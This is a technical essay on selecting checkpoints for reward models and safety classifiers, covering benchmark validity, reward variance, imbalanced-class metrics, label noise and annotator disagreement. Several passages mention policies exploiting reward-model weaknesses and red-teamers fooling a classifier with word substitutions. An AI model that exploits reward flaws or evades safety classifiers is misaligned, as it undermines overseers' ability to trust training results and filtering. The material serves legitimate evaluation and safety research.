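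The work above used a reward model in place of human judges. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) collected human judgments of the final policies to validate a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. They used each of nine public reward models to rank responses by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then trained a copy of Llama on each set of rankings with DPO (direct preference optimization), which learns from preferred and rejected responses without reinforcement learning. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the trained copies.

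Of the measures Frick and colleagues computed on human preferences, pairwise accuracy best predicted how well these policies performed. Measures of whether a reward model ranked whole language models correctly had almost no predictive value. A reward model's score in its weakest category of prompts also predicted policy performance better than its average score did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that the policy exploits any area where the reward model is weak. A team could therefore reject a checkpoint that gains half a point overall but loses five points on one kind of prompt, provided there are enough labels of that kind to trust the drop.

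The correlations come from only nine reward models, though. The benchmark's overall correlation is 0.77, and with nine models the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared dozens of combinations of measures and categories, so the highest correlations are partly due to luck. And because human votes define success here, learning the voters' weaknesses counts in a reward model's favor. When the researchers adjusted the votes for style, accuracy on human preferences became slightly less predictive, while accuracy on questions with checkable answers remained as predictive as before.

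### RewardBench 2 and the second epoch

*RewardBench 2* relies on human preferences as little as possible. Its tasks include factual accuracy, mathematics and following exact instructions. In most of them, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. Across 113 reward models, the average benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 selection.

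Benchmark scores were much less closely related to results after PPO. Nine reward models from the same family as the policy, with suitable training prompts, scored between 49.8 and 68.7 on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7 on other tests. The untrained policy scored 54.1. Within this group, only reward models that the researchers had deliberately ruined with flipped labels produced clearly worse policies. Three reward models built on a different model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, had the highest benchmark scores, at 69 to 73, but the policies trained with them scored only 54.5 to 56.4. All checkpoints from one run have the same base model, so a mismatch with the policy's family doesn't help choose between them, but it can make the whole run useless for a particular policy.

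The same project also compared training lengths directly, which its list of best models did not do. The researchers trained reward models for one, two and three epochs under five configurations, using preference data from the Tulu and Skywork projects. The table gives the models' average benchmark scores.

| Base model and data | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
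| Tulu, Tulu data | 0.000001 | 57.2 | **60.1** | 60.0 |
| Tulu, Tulu data | 0.000003 | 60.0 | **63.5** | 61.9 |
| Tulu, Tulu data | 0.00002 | **55.6** | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu, Skywork data | 0.000003 | 65.6 | **66.7** | 66.1 |
| Qwen, Tulu data | 0.000003 | 63.4 | **63.7** | 62.2 |

Two epochs were best in four of the five configurations, though some of the gains are small enough to be due to chance. At the highest learning rate, every additional epoch made the model worse. The number of epochs is therefore not very informative without the learning rate. GPT-4o wrote the labels in the Tulu data, so the best number of epochs for human labels may differ.

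The damage from overtraining also depended on how the researchers used the reward model. At the highest learning rate, training for three epochs instead of one lowered the benchmark score by 5.8 points and the best-of-16 result by 3.5, but the PPO result by only 0.5. The PPO drop may be small partly because the researchers reported the best policy checkpoint from each run, and stopping the policy at the right moment can hide a reward model's faults. An average over nine benchmarks might also miss some faults, such as a learned preference for flattery.

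### Accuracy and the spread of scores

PPO's updates depend on how far apart a reward model scores responses, as well as how it ranks them. Suppose a policy usually writes one of two responses to a prompt, and one is better. One reward model scores the worse response 0.50 and the better one 0.51, and another scores them 0.2 and 0.8. Both rank the pair correctly, but the policy's update is proportional to the difference in scores, so the second reward model moves the policy 60 times as fast.

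Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyze this effect in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* using reward variance, the variance of the scores a reward model gives to a policy's own responses. They prove that the time a policy needs to improve by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance raised to the power −1/3. Dividing the variance by 1,000 therefore multiplies this lower bound by 10, however accurate the reward model is.

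Variance has the same weakness as the margin, because doubling every score quadruples the variance. Razin and colleagues therefore put all reward models on a common scale before comparing their variances. Even then, a reward model can have low variance if its large score differences involve only responses that the policy rarely generates. For the same reason, the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another.

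In their main experiment, they used a public reward model as the ground truth and trained five other reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by compressing the ground-truth scores without changing their order. The table leaves out two of the mixtures.

| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
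|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed ground truth | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed ground truth improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models. During the first couple of epochs of policy training, one of the imperfect reward models worked better than the ground truth. With longer training, the true quality of policies trained on imperfect models levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. After one epoch, the improvement in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy alone was negative, partly because the experiment included a perfectly accurate model built to improve the policy slowly.

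Two studies appear to conflict on whether to test reward models on the policy's own responses. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback but low accuracy on the policy's own responses did poorly. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing on the policy's responses. This is probably because Wen's reward models differed from one another in label noise, which lowers accuracy on all responses, while Razin's differed in the kind of responses they were trained on. Checkpoints can differ in either way, so including some of the policy's own responses in the held-out set is an easy precaution.

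Best-of-N uses only the top-ranked response, so the spread of scores is irrelevant, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. For reinforcement learning, a team can compute the variance of each checkpoint's rescaled scores on a few hundred unlabeled prompts. It is reasonable to reject checkpoints with unusually low variance, but not to prefer the one with the highest. In another of their experiments, the reward model with the highest variance was inaccurate, and training against it raised its own scores the most without producing the best policy.

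### What each test costs and can miss

*RewardBench 2* reports computing times that allow a rough comparison for a reward model with 8 billion weights. Scoring the benchmark's roughly 7,500 responses took about eight minutes, training for one epoch took 64 GPU-hours, and each PPO run occupied 16 GPUs for two days. The best-of-N figure below assumes 500 prompts with 16 candidates each.

| Test | Computing cost per checkpoint | What it can miss |
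|---|---|---|
| Held-out comparisons | About 8 minutes | Errors on responses unlike those in the set; low reward variance |
| Best-of-N trial | About 9 minutes, after generating the candidates once | Errors that appear only when training moves the policy further; low reward variance |
| Full policy training | 768 GPU-hours | Small differences between checkpoints; whether the reward model or the policy training caused a problem |

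All three tests also need human or automated judges, and if the judges share the original annotators' biases, none of the tests will reveal those biases. In a best-of-N trial, the judges can skip every prompt for which two checkpoints choose the same response. The trial also tests the reward model on responses it would select, where its errors matter most. In the Preference Proxy Evaluations, many reward models chose worse programs on a coding benchmark as the number of candidates grew, which a single accuracy figure wouldn't have shown.

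Full policy training is the most realistic test, but it often separates similar checkpoints poorly. In the PPO experiments for *RewardBench 2*, two reward models with the same base model, data, learning rate and number of epochs led to policies that scored 59.5 and 60.3. That gap is two thirds of the range of policy scores across the nine sound reward models. Training a policy for each of ten checkpoints would take 7,680 GPU-hours, as much as 120 epochs of reward-model training, and still leave differences of this size unexplained.

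A team can reasonably use accuracy on held-out comparisons, measured separately for each category of prompt, to drop the clearly worse checkpoints, then run best-of-N trials on the two or three that remain. Full policy training is worth doing for the checkpoint the team intends to use, mainly to find out whether it works with that policy and how far the policy can train before its responses get worse.

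## Choosing a safety classifier when harmful items are rare

A reward model compares responses to the same prompt, but a safety classifier decides whether to block each item on its own. On most services nearly all items are harmless, so accuracy is a poor measure for choosing a checkpoint. If 1% of items are harmful, a classifier that never flags anything is 99% accurate.

*Protect* (Avinash, Pareek and Hada, 2025) compared several safety classifiers on 6,007 texts, of which 446 were toxic. Meta's LlamaGuard-4 classified 90.6% of them correctly, which is lower than the 92.6% it would have scored by labeling every text non-toxic.

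### Measures for two kinds of mistake

A classifier can flag a harmful item (a true positive, TP), flag a benign one (a false positive, FP), miss a harmful one (a false negative, FN) or pass a benign one (a true negative, TN). The usual measures combine these four counts:

- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that are harmful, TP / (TP + FP).
- **Recall** is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, TP / (TP + FN). The miss rate is 1 minus recall.
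- **False-positive rate** is the share of benign items that the classifier flags, FP / (FP + TN).
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which works out to 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

F1 leaves out true negatives, so many easy benign items can't inflate it. LlamaGuard-4's F1 on the toxic texts was only 37.6%. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, calls F1 a reliable indicator of correct safety judgments. Its reliability depends on the test set, because precision changes with the share of harmful items. For example, a late checkpoint could have the higher F1 on a balanced benchmark, while an early one has the higher F1 in realistic traffic.

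| Checkpoint | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 if half the items are harmful | F1 if 1% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 75% | 0.5% | 0.85 | **0.67** |
| Late | 90% | 5% | **0.92** | 0.26 |

Recall and the false-positive rate don't have this problem, since each uses items of only one class. But both depend on the threshold, the score above which the classifier flags an item. If every checkpoint uses a threshold of 0.5, one could look better at finding harm merely because it flags more of everything. To compare checkpoints fairly, a team can set each one's threshold so that it flags, say, 1% of benign items, and then compare recall, a measure called recall at a fixed false-positive rate.

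*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the threshold can matter. The researchers trained a language model with 8 billion weights to write out its reasoning before judging whether a text was safe. At the default threshold, it caught 76.9% of harmful items, averaged over nine tests, and flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. If 1% of traffic were harmful, that would mean about 20 false alarms for every harmful item caught. When false positives were limited to 1%, the model caught only 13.8% of harmful items. Without the reasoning step, it caught 40.0% at the same limit, even though reasoning generally improved accuracy. The researchers explain this by saying that reasoning pushed most scores close to 0 or 1, so many mistakes had scores as extreme as those of correct answers, and no threshold could separate them.

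Scarce harmful examples can lead developers to choose a checkpoint using benign data alone, which is risky. In *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), an audit of software that detects computer intrusions, choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss on benign activity picked the first checkpoint evaluated in six of the ten runs of one simple detector. A more complex detector then looked far better than the simple one, but the gap was much smaller between their final checkpoints.

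### A perfect classifier with 31% recall

Label errors distort these measures most when harm is rare. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 held-out prompts are harmful, and that annotators label 10% of the harmful prompts benign and 2% of the benign prompts harmful. Of the 2,880 prompts labeled harmful, 900 are harmful and 1,980 are benign. More than two thirds of the "harmful" labels are therefore wrong, even though about 98% of all labels are correct.

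A perfect classifier flags exactly the 1,000 harmful prompts. Of these, 900 are labeled harmful, so its measured precision is 90%. Its measured recall is only 31%, because 2,880 prompts are labeled harmful in total and it flags 900 of them.

A model can raise its measured recall by learning the annotators' false alarms, which can mislead checkpoint selection. Suppose many of the 1,980 false alarms are innocent questions with alarming words, such as the programmer's question about killing a child process. The early checkpoint in the next table makes mistakes unrelated to the annotators'. The late one has learned to react to alarming words. Of the 1,500 benign prompts it flags, annotators also labeled 1,200 harmful.

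| Classifier | Harmful prompts flagged | Benign prompts flagged | Actual precision | Actual recall | Actual F1 | Measured precision | Measured recall | Measured F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1,000 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 90% | 31% | 0.46 |
| Early | 900 | 500 | 64% | 90% | 0.75 | 59% | 28% | 0.38 |
| Late | 800 | 1,500 | 35% | 80% | 0.48 | 83% | 67% | **0.74** |

The late checkpoint catches fewer harmful prompts and blocks three times as many harmless ones, but its F1 measured against the noisy labels is nearly twice the early checkpoint's and well above what a perfect classifier would score. Comparing the checkpoints at the same false-positive rate wouldn't correct the ranking, because against these labels the late checkpoint has both higher recall and a lower false-positive rate (0.4% compared with 0.6%).

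F1 can pick the wrong checkpoint even if the annotators' errors are random within each class. In a hypothetical test set with 1,000 harmful prompts, one checkpoint flags 800 of them and 200 benign prompts, while another flags 900 and 600. The first has the higher true F1, 0.80 against 0.72, but the second scores slightly higher on the noisy labels, 0.375 against 0.373. This happens because annotators mislabel so many benign prompts as harmful that each additional flag on a benign prompt lowers F1 proportionally less.

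Recall at a fixed false-positive rate does rank checkpoints correctly under errors of this kind. Let a be the share of "harmful" labels that are wrong and b the share of "benign" labels that are wrong. A checkpoint with actual recall R and actual false-positive rate F will have

measured recall = (1 − a)R + aF

measured false-positive rate = bR + (1 − b)F.

If two checkpoints have the same measured false-positive rate, the one with higher R must have lower F. As long as a + b is below 1, it also has higher measured recall. The checkpoint with higher measured recall therefore catches more harmful items and raises fewer false alarms.

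The measure becomes less informative when b is large, as it can be on a balanced benchmark. With 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign prompts and the same error rates as before, 100 of the 1,080 prompts labeled benign are actually harmful. A perfect classifier would reach a 1% false-positive limit after about 108 flags, all of them correct, and its measured recall would be about 11%. Very low recall at a strict limit, like the 13.8% above, may therefore result partly from label errors. A validation set with a realistic share of harmful prompts reduces this problem because few of the prompts labeled benign are then harmful.

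### LeanGuard and random label noise

Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, argues that recall at a strict false-positive limit matters more than F1 at the default threshold, because services have to keep false alarms low. The paper's evidence comes from LeanGuard, a safety classifier with 395 million weights that doesn't write out any reasoning. Two reasoning classifiers from the GuardReasoner family had average F1 scores within about a point of LeanGuard's. At a 1% false-positive rate, however, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful items, while a reasoning classifier caught 10.1%. Na's argument seems right, provided that the benign items in the test resemble the traffic the classifier will face.

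Na also measured how wrong training labels affect LeanGuard. Na randomly flipped a share of the labels in the 127,465-example training set, then trained for one epoch. The scores below are F1 averaged over three tasks: finding harmful prompts, finding harmful responses and recognizing refusals. T5 is an older language model with 220 million weights.

| Training labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
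|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard, F1 | 83.04 | 82.16 | 81.54 | 80.56 |
| T5, F1 | 80.02 | 78.68 | 76.99 | 75.43 |

LeanGuard's score fell by about 0.81 points for every 10% of labels flipped. This comes from a single noise experiment, but the decline was steady, and the 2.5-point loss at 30% is far larger than the typical variation of 0.26 points between training runs.

Symmetric noise is a mild test because random flips largely cancel out and the model has little chance to memorize them in a single epoch. Moderators who mark every mention of killing as harmful would create fewer wrong labels than a 30% flip rate, but those labels would all push the model toward the same mistake. Na also added the flips to a dataset that may already have contained errors. The result is good evidence that scattered misclicks do little damage to a classifier trained this way. It isn't evidence about checkpoint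 selection, because Na corrupted only the training labels and didn't use noisy labels to choose among checkpoints.

### Checking the labels behind the misses

When a classifier has only a few misses left, its measured miss rate can depend mainly on which labels are correct. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, ran into this problem with a classifier it trained to block any story continuation in which a character was injured (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*). At a very cautious threshold, which rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations, the final classifier missed two of the 2,447 items labeled injurious in a test set of 100,033.

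The researchers printed both misses. In one, a character remarks that someone "didn't look so good" the last time they met, which could mean that he was injured, ill or drunk. The other mentions a "past life", which only technically implies a death. The four versions of the classifier missed four different items in total, and the researchers considered only one of those items clearly injurious. The first and final versions each missed two items, but of these two versions, only the first missed the clearly injurious one.

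Two people labeled every test item, and a third settled disagreements. The two disagreed on only 391 items, or 0.4%, but that is almost 200 times the number of misses. Because of a miscommunication, labelers had no "Unsure" option for the test set, so they had to answer yes or no even when the text was ambiguous. A soft label, which records the share of annotators giving each answer, would have preserved that uncertainty.

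*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, examined such cases on a larger scale. It describes a classifier built around a detailed written policy, which the company calls a constitution. Astroware used this policy to judge 1,420 cases in which its classifier disagreed with public benchmarks. It decided that the benchmark label was wrong in 51.5% of cases, the classifier was wrong in 45.6%, and the rest were too ambiguous to settle. It found the label wrong in 77% of the apparent misses but only 3% of the apparent false alarms. With the corrected labels, the smaller HaloGuard model's miss rate fell from 9.5% to 3.1%, and its F1 rose from 0.909 to 0.953.

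Some of the corrections are easy to accept, such as those to "Tell me a joke about men" and "Write a plan for world domination", which the benchmark had marked as harmful. Others depend on the policy. A Spanish request for how to "stalk" a Facebook photo counts as safe under HaloGuard's constitution because looking at public photos is legal, but a moderator who worries about harassment could reasonably disagree. A classifier trained on a policy has an advantage when its developer uses the same policy to settle disputed labels.

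The report calls its corrected figures conservative, partly because it left ambiguous cases as failures. But Astroware reviewed only the items where the classifier disagreed with the label, so wrong labels that the classifier matched still counted as successes. In the earlier example, if a flawless reviewer corrected every wrong label that disagreed with the late checkpoint, the checkpoint's measured F1 would rise from 0.74 to 0.89, although its actual F1 is 0.48. The reviewer would never see the 1,200 harmless items that both the checkpoint and the annotators marked as harmful. After the same correction, the early checkpoint would score 0.76 and still look worse.

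A team can avoid this by pooling the reviews and applying every correction to both checkpoints. The early checkpoint disagrees with nearly all the false alarms that the late one has learned, so a reviewer who checks the early checkpoint's failures would see them. In the example, about 20 of the 100,000 labels would still be wrong after fewer than 4,000 reviews. Pooling doesn't help when all the checkpoints share the annotators' mistake, so the reviewer should also check a random sample of items on which the annotators and all the checkpoints agree.

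HaloGuard's corrected figures also have a smaller problem. The false-positive rate fell from 4.3% to 3.2%, which the report attributes mainly to missed prompts being relabeled as benign and so enlarging the pool of benign prompts. But the reported precision and recall imply roughly two benign prompts for every harmful one, and at that ratio the corrections should have lowered the rate only to about 4%. Averaging over several benchmarks may explain the gap, but it is still a reason to treat the corrected numbers as approximate.

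Avinash and colleagues revised a whole dataset because they had found that many labels in public safety datasets were based on keywords rather than context. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to reassess each item and explain its answer. This changed 20.9% of the 48,218 text labels, 9,738 from unsafe to safe and 341 from safe to unsafe. HaloGuard's review used a different method and also mostly overturned "harmful" labels, which suggests that safe items are often mislabeled as harmful in this kind of data.

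The 48,218 texts include both the training set and the test set. Avinash and colleagues trained their classifier, Protect, on Gemini's labels and tested it on texts that Gemini had relabeled. They left Gemini out of their comparison because it was the teacher model, but Protect benefits from the same connection, and the rival classifiers don't. If Gemini is too lenient toward some kind of insult, Protect could learn that leniency and score higher for it.

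The original labels weren't necessarily better. Keyword labels make poor test labels, and the researchers checked samples of Gemini's changes by hand. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also slightly beat Protect at finding toxic texts, with an F1 of 83.4% to 82.7%, so the new labels didn't guarantee that Protect would score higher. But the size of its lead elsewhere is uncertain. The test would be more convincing if outside reviewers labeled a random sample of the texts without seeing the old label, Gemini's answer or any classifier's output.

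### Weak categories

A classifier can have high overall recall and still miss an entire category of harm. If 10 of 1,000 harmful prompts concern self-harm, missing all of them lowers overall recall by only one percentage point. Teams should therefore compute recall for each category of harm and the false-positive rate for each group of benign prompts.

A classifier's performance can vary widely between types of harm and between languages. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, the safety classifier checkpoint that did best on validation data had an F1 of 0.96 on jailbreaks and 0.29 on toxic text. HaloGuard's smaller model wrongly flagged 4.3% of safe prompts in English but 68.5% in a group of Indian languages and 62.7% in a group of Southeast Asian ones. Its miss rates in those languages were slightly lower than in English, so a team that looked only at recall would have concluded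 that the model handled them well.

A poor result in one category may call for a different threshold rather than a different checkpoint. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes setting a separate threshold for each label, looser for high-risk categories and stricter for topics that are usually legitimate. Changing the threshold works only if the model ranks harmful items in that category above benign ones. If it doesn't, a looser threshold mostly adds false alarms, and an earlier or later checkpoint may do better. Each category also needs enough labeled items for a reliable comparison, since with only ten harmful items, one changed verdict moves recall by ten points.

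### Unfamiliar inputs

A deployed classifier will encounter jailbreaks and slang that no one anticipated when collecting its data, and the checkpoint that does best on familiar data may not handle these best. Redwood's first and final classifiers each missed two of 2,447 injuries in ordinary stories, so that test showed no difference in misses. But people trying to fool them using a word-substitution tool needed 13 minutes per success against the first classifier and 26 against the final one.

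If a model can detect that an input is unlike its training data, the system can pass that input to a person. Most of the evidence on such detection comes from image classifiers. In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) trained 396 of them, most with noisy labels, and tested 20 methods of detecting unfamiliar images. For almost all the methods, the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy detected unfamiliar images better than the last checkpoint did. This supports ordinary early stopping, though the researchers chose checkpoints using correct validation labels.

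They also found that the link between accuracy and detection varied widely between methods and was strongest for one that treats low confidence as a sign of unfamiliarity. That method was often no better than chance at telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones the classifier had mislabelled, so its apparent success at detection came largely from the classifier making few mistakes.

Other work gives more reason to doubt that one checkpoint will be best at both tasks. *Unleashing Mask* (2023) reports that a model from the middle of training, before its accuracy has peaked, can detect unfamiliar images better than the final one. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, compared 56 image classifiers of the same design, trained with different methods. Detection improved with accuracy up to the level of the standard model, then declined slightly among more accurate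 ones, with a rank correlation of −0.08. These were separately trained models, not checkpoints from one run, but the results still show that gains in accuracy don't reliably bring better detection.

A safety team can test this by holding out a few types of attack, or a language, from both training and ordinary validation. It then needs a rule for combining the ordinary and held-out scores, which may rank checkpoints differently. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) suggests keeping the checkpoints whose validation accuracy is within a set margin of the best, then ranking only those by a second measure. The paper's second measure is how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. For a safety classifier, the first measure could be recall at an acceptable false-positive rate, and the second could be recall on the held-out attacks. Filtering on the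 first measure matters because the paper found that selecting on the second alone could return an early checkpoint with low accuracy.

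## When annotators disagree about the right answer

Suppose ten moderators read a short story in which a character uses a slur, and six mark it unsafe. They may disagree because some of them made a mistake, because the policy is unclear, or because they have different views of what is harmful. Ranking checkpoints by target accuracy assumes that one label is correct and that the moderators who chose the other made a mistake. The appropriate selection signal depends on why the moderators disagree, and different signals can favor different checkpoints.

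### Error, ambiguity and real differences

If each item has a right answer, the votes against it are errors. The team should then rank checkpoints by accuracy on the correct labels, which it usually estimates by majority vote. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) mentions a common refinement that gives more weight to annotators who seem more reliable. The best argument for treating dissent as error is that people make mistakes, often enough to contradict themselves when they see the same item again. The main objection is that a majority label treats a 6–4 split the same as a 10–0 one. When most annotators make the same mistake, majority voting also records that mistake as the correct answer.

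If 60% of moderators label a story unsafe and the policy doesn't cover fiction, neither side is mistaken. The natural target is then the vote share, recorded as a soft label of 60% unsafe. A service can use that label, for instance, to send borderline items to a person. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) object in *The Disagreement Deconvolution* that a service must eventually block an item or let it through, so a model that reproduces the vote shares perfectly can still make decisions that many people reject. A team that controls the policy may do better to clarify it than to look for the checkpoint that best reproduces the moderators' disagreement.

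Moderators may also understand both the story and the policy and still disagree, perhaps because some of them have been called the slur and others haven't. A pooled score doesn't show whose judgment a checkpoint follows, so the team should compute a score for each group. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) goes further and has the developer choose explicitly whose labels the model should follow, because majority vote overrides minority groups. Data can't settle how much each group should count. Scores for small groups are also imprecise, and a group that casts a tenth of the votes has a margin of error about three times as wide as that of the whole set.

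### One story, two targets

Suppose one checkpoint gives the story a 0.95 probability of being unsafe and another gives it 0.60. If p is this probability, the log loss (binary cross-entropy) is −ln p against the majority label and −(0.6 ln p + 0.4 ln(1 − p)) against the 60/40 vote split.

| Probability of "unsafe" | Log loss, majority label | Log loss, ten votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | **0.05** | 1.23 |
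| 0.60 | 0.51 | **0.67** |

The first checkpoint scores better against the majority label, but the second scores better against the annotators' votes. Their accuracy on the story is the same because both flag it at the usual threshold of 0.5.

A team doesn't need ten votes per item to use the vote target. If a randomly chosen moderator labels each held-out item once, the log loss on those single votes has the same expected value as the log loss on the full vote shares. Ordinary validation loss on single votes therefore favors the 0.60 checkpoint. If the team collected more votes and reduced them to majority labels, the loss would favor the 0.95 checkpoint instead, and the team might not notice that it had changed the target.

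*Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) shows the same equivalence for training, where drawing one vote per item in each epoch gives the same expected loss as training on the soft label. In its image experiments, training on individual votes worked better than training on soft labels when each item had only a few votes, and equally well when the full distribution was available.

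Scoring each group separately can change the choice again. Suppose five of the ten moderators belong to the group the slur targets, and all five vote "unsafe", while only one of the other five does. The 0.60 checkpoint has a log loss of 0.51 on the targeted group's votes and 0.84 on the others'. For the 0.95 checkpoint, the losses are 0.05 and 2.41. A team that wants to limit the higher of the two losses would choose the 0.60 checkpoint, but one that has decided to follow the targeted group would choose the 0.95 checkpoint.

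| Treatment | How the story counts | What the team needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Unsafe | Several votes per item | A narrow split looks like certainty |
| Soft label | 60% unsafe | One random vote per item for log loss, more to see the shares | Slips and real differences look the same |
| Per-group scores | 100% unsafe for one group, 20% for the other | Annotators' group membership and enough votes in each group | Scores for small groups are unreliable |
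| Dropping contested items | Not at all | Several votes per item | The score leaves out the hardest decisions |

Soft labels also work with measures based on yes-or-no decisions. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate-speech classifiers, counts a flagged item as partly a true positive and partly a false positive. If k of N annotators marked the item as hateful, the true-positive share is (k + 1)/(N + 2). Six votes out of ten give 58%, and three out of three give only 80%, because three votes are weak evidence that all annotators would agree.

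Dropping contested items is harder to justify. Gordon and colleagues point out that this removes the most challenging items and hides opinions that users still hold, even though similar items keep arriving after deployment. Dropping them does less harm when the disagreement is only about taste. Most teams seem better off keeping the contested items and reporting scores on them separately.

### What people disagree about

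Reward models face the same problem. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual annotators' votes behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, leaving aside pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

Zhang and colleagues then examined samples of these pairs and assigned causes, often more than one per pair. Response length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones, and an unclear prompt in 20% and 22%. Errors in the responses, which some annotators may have missed or weighed differently, played a part in 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotator error.

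That conclusion is plausible, but the researchers identified the causes by interpreting fairly small samples. A disagreement about length also has more than one possible explanation, since some people want a fuller answer and others mistake length for quality.

Using a language model as the judge doesn't avoid the problem. The automated judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs on which annotators disagreed, and in 73% of the pairs on which they agreed. When annotators disagreed about a pair in which one response complied with the request and the other refused, the judge chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

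### Outvoted minorities

Votes record which response people prefer but usually not how much it matters to them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) illustrates this with an imaginary chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose including the information reduces the benefit to 80% of students by one unit each and increases it for the other 20% by ten units each. The average benefit rises by 1.2 units per student, but four out of five students vote against including it. A reward-model checkpoint that penalizes the information will have higher accuracy on the held-out votes than one that rewards it.

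A sufficiently flexible Bradley-Terry model, given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen responses, provably ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats another one. This ranking matches the ranking by average benefit to users if individual departures from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, as they might if people merely made random errors of judgment. Otherwise the two rankings can differ, and provably no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. Collecting more held-out votes therefore can't reveal that a checkpoint neglects a minority with a lot at stake. Ratings of how much each response helps could reveal this, but they also give more influence to people with extreme preferences.

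As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each response. One version predicts a mean and a variance, and the other predicts probabilities for a fixed set of score levels. They tested both on HH-RLHF, where annotators judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The models had no information about which criterion applied. In the mean-and-variance version, the text explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness data alone, 77% for harmlessness data alone, and 53% for the two combined. A team can treat a drop like this as a sign that its labels mix different standards. The absolute figures are less informative, since the other version gave 63%, 53% and 41% for the same data.

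The distributions also helped with jailbreaks. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data ranked the jailbroken response above a safe one for 25% of jailbreak prompts. The score-level version did so for 32% when ranking responses by their average score, but for only 13% when ranking them by a score near the bottom of each distribution. Its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%, two points below the ordinary model's. The drop from 32% to 13% came from changing the ranking method while keeping the same checkpoint.

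Zhang and colleagues later found less favorable results. They trained reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, then measured each model's accuracy on individual votes and how well it detected pairs that strongly divided annotators. For detection, they used the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model ranks a random divisive pair as more divisive than a random pair on which people agreed. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

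| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, 2023 method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, revised method | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |

The 2023 method was barely more accurate than chance on MultiPref. The revised method, which also learns from ties and from how strong each preference is, matched the Bradley-Terry models' accuracy and detected disagreement better. A team that compared only accuracy would have almost no reason to choose the revised model over a Bradley-Terry model, even though only the revised model has learned anything about which pairs divide people.

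Checkpoints from a single run could differ in the same way, so the signal used to choose among them matters. Zhang and colleagues evaluated checkpoints every quarter of an epoch for up to ten epochs and kept the "best performing" one, but they don't say whether they judged performance by accuracy, detection or something else.

### Does matching the votes require retraining?

A team that wants its classifier to predict vote shares may not need to train it on them. Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, measured how much of the benefit comes from adjusting a finished model's probabilities. Five crowdworkers rated each of 106,618 Instagram comments as not cyberbullying, mild, moderate or severe. The study uses the 9,553 comments that at least three workers considered cyberbullying and for which one severity level received the most votes. All five workers chose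 the same severity for only 4.1% of these. This low agreement isn't typical of moderation as a whole, because the study excluded the 89% of comments that most workers considered harmless.

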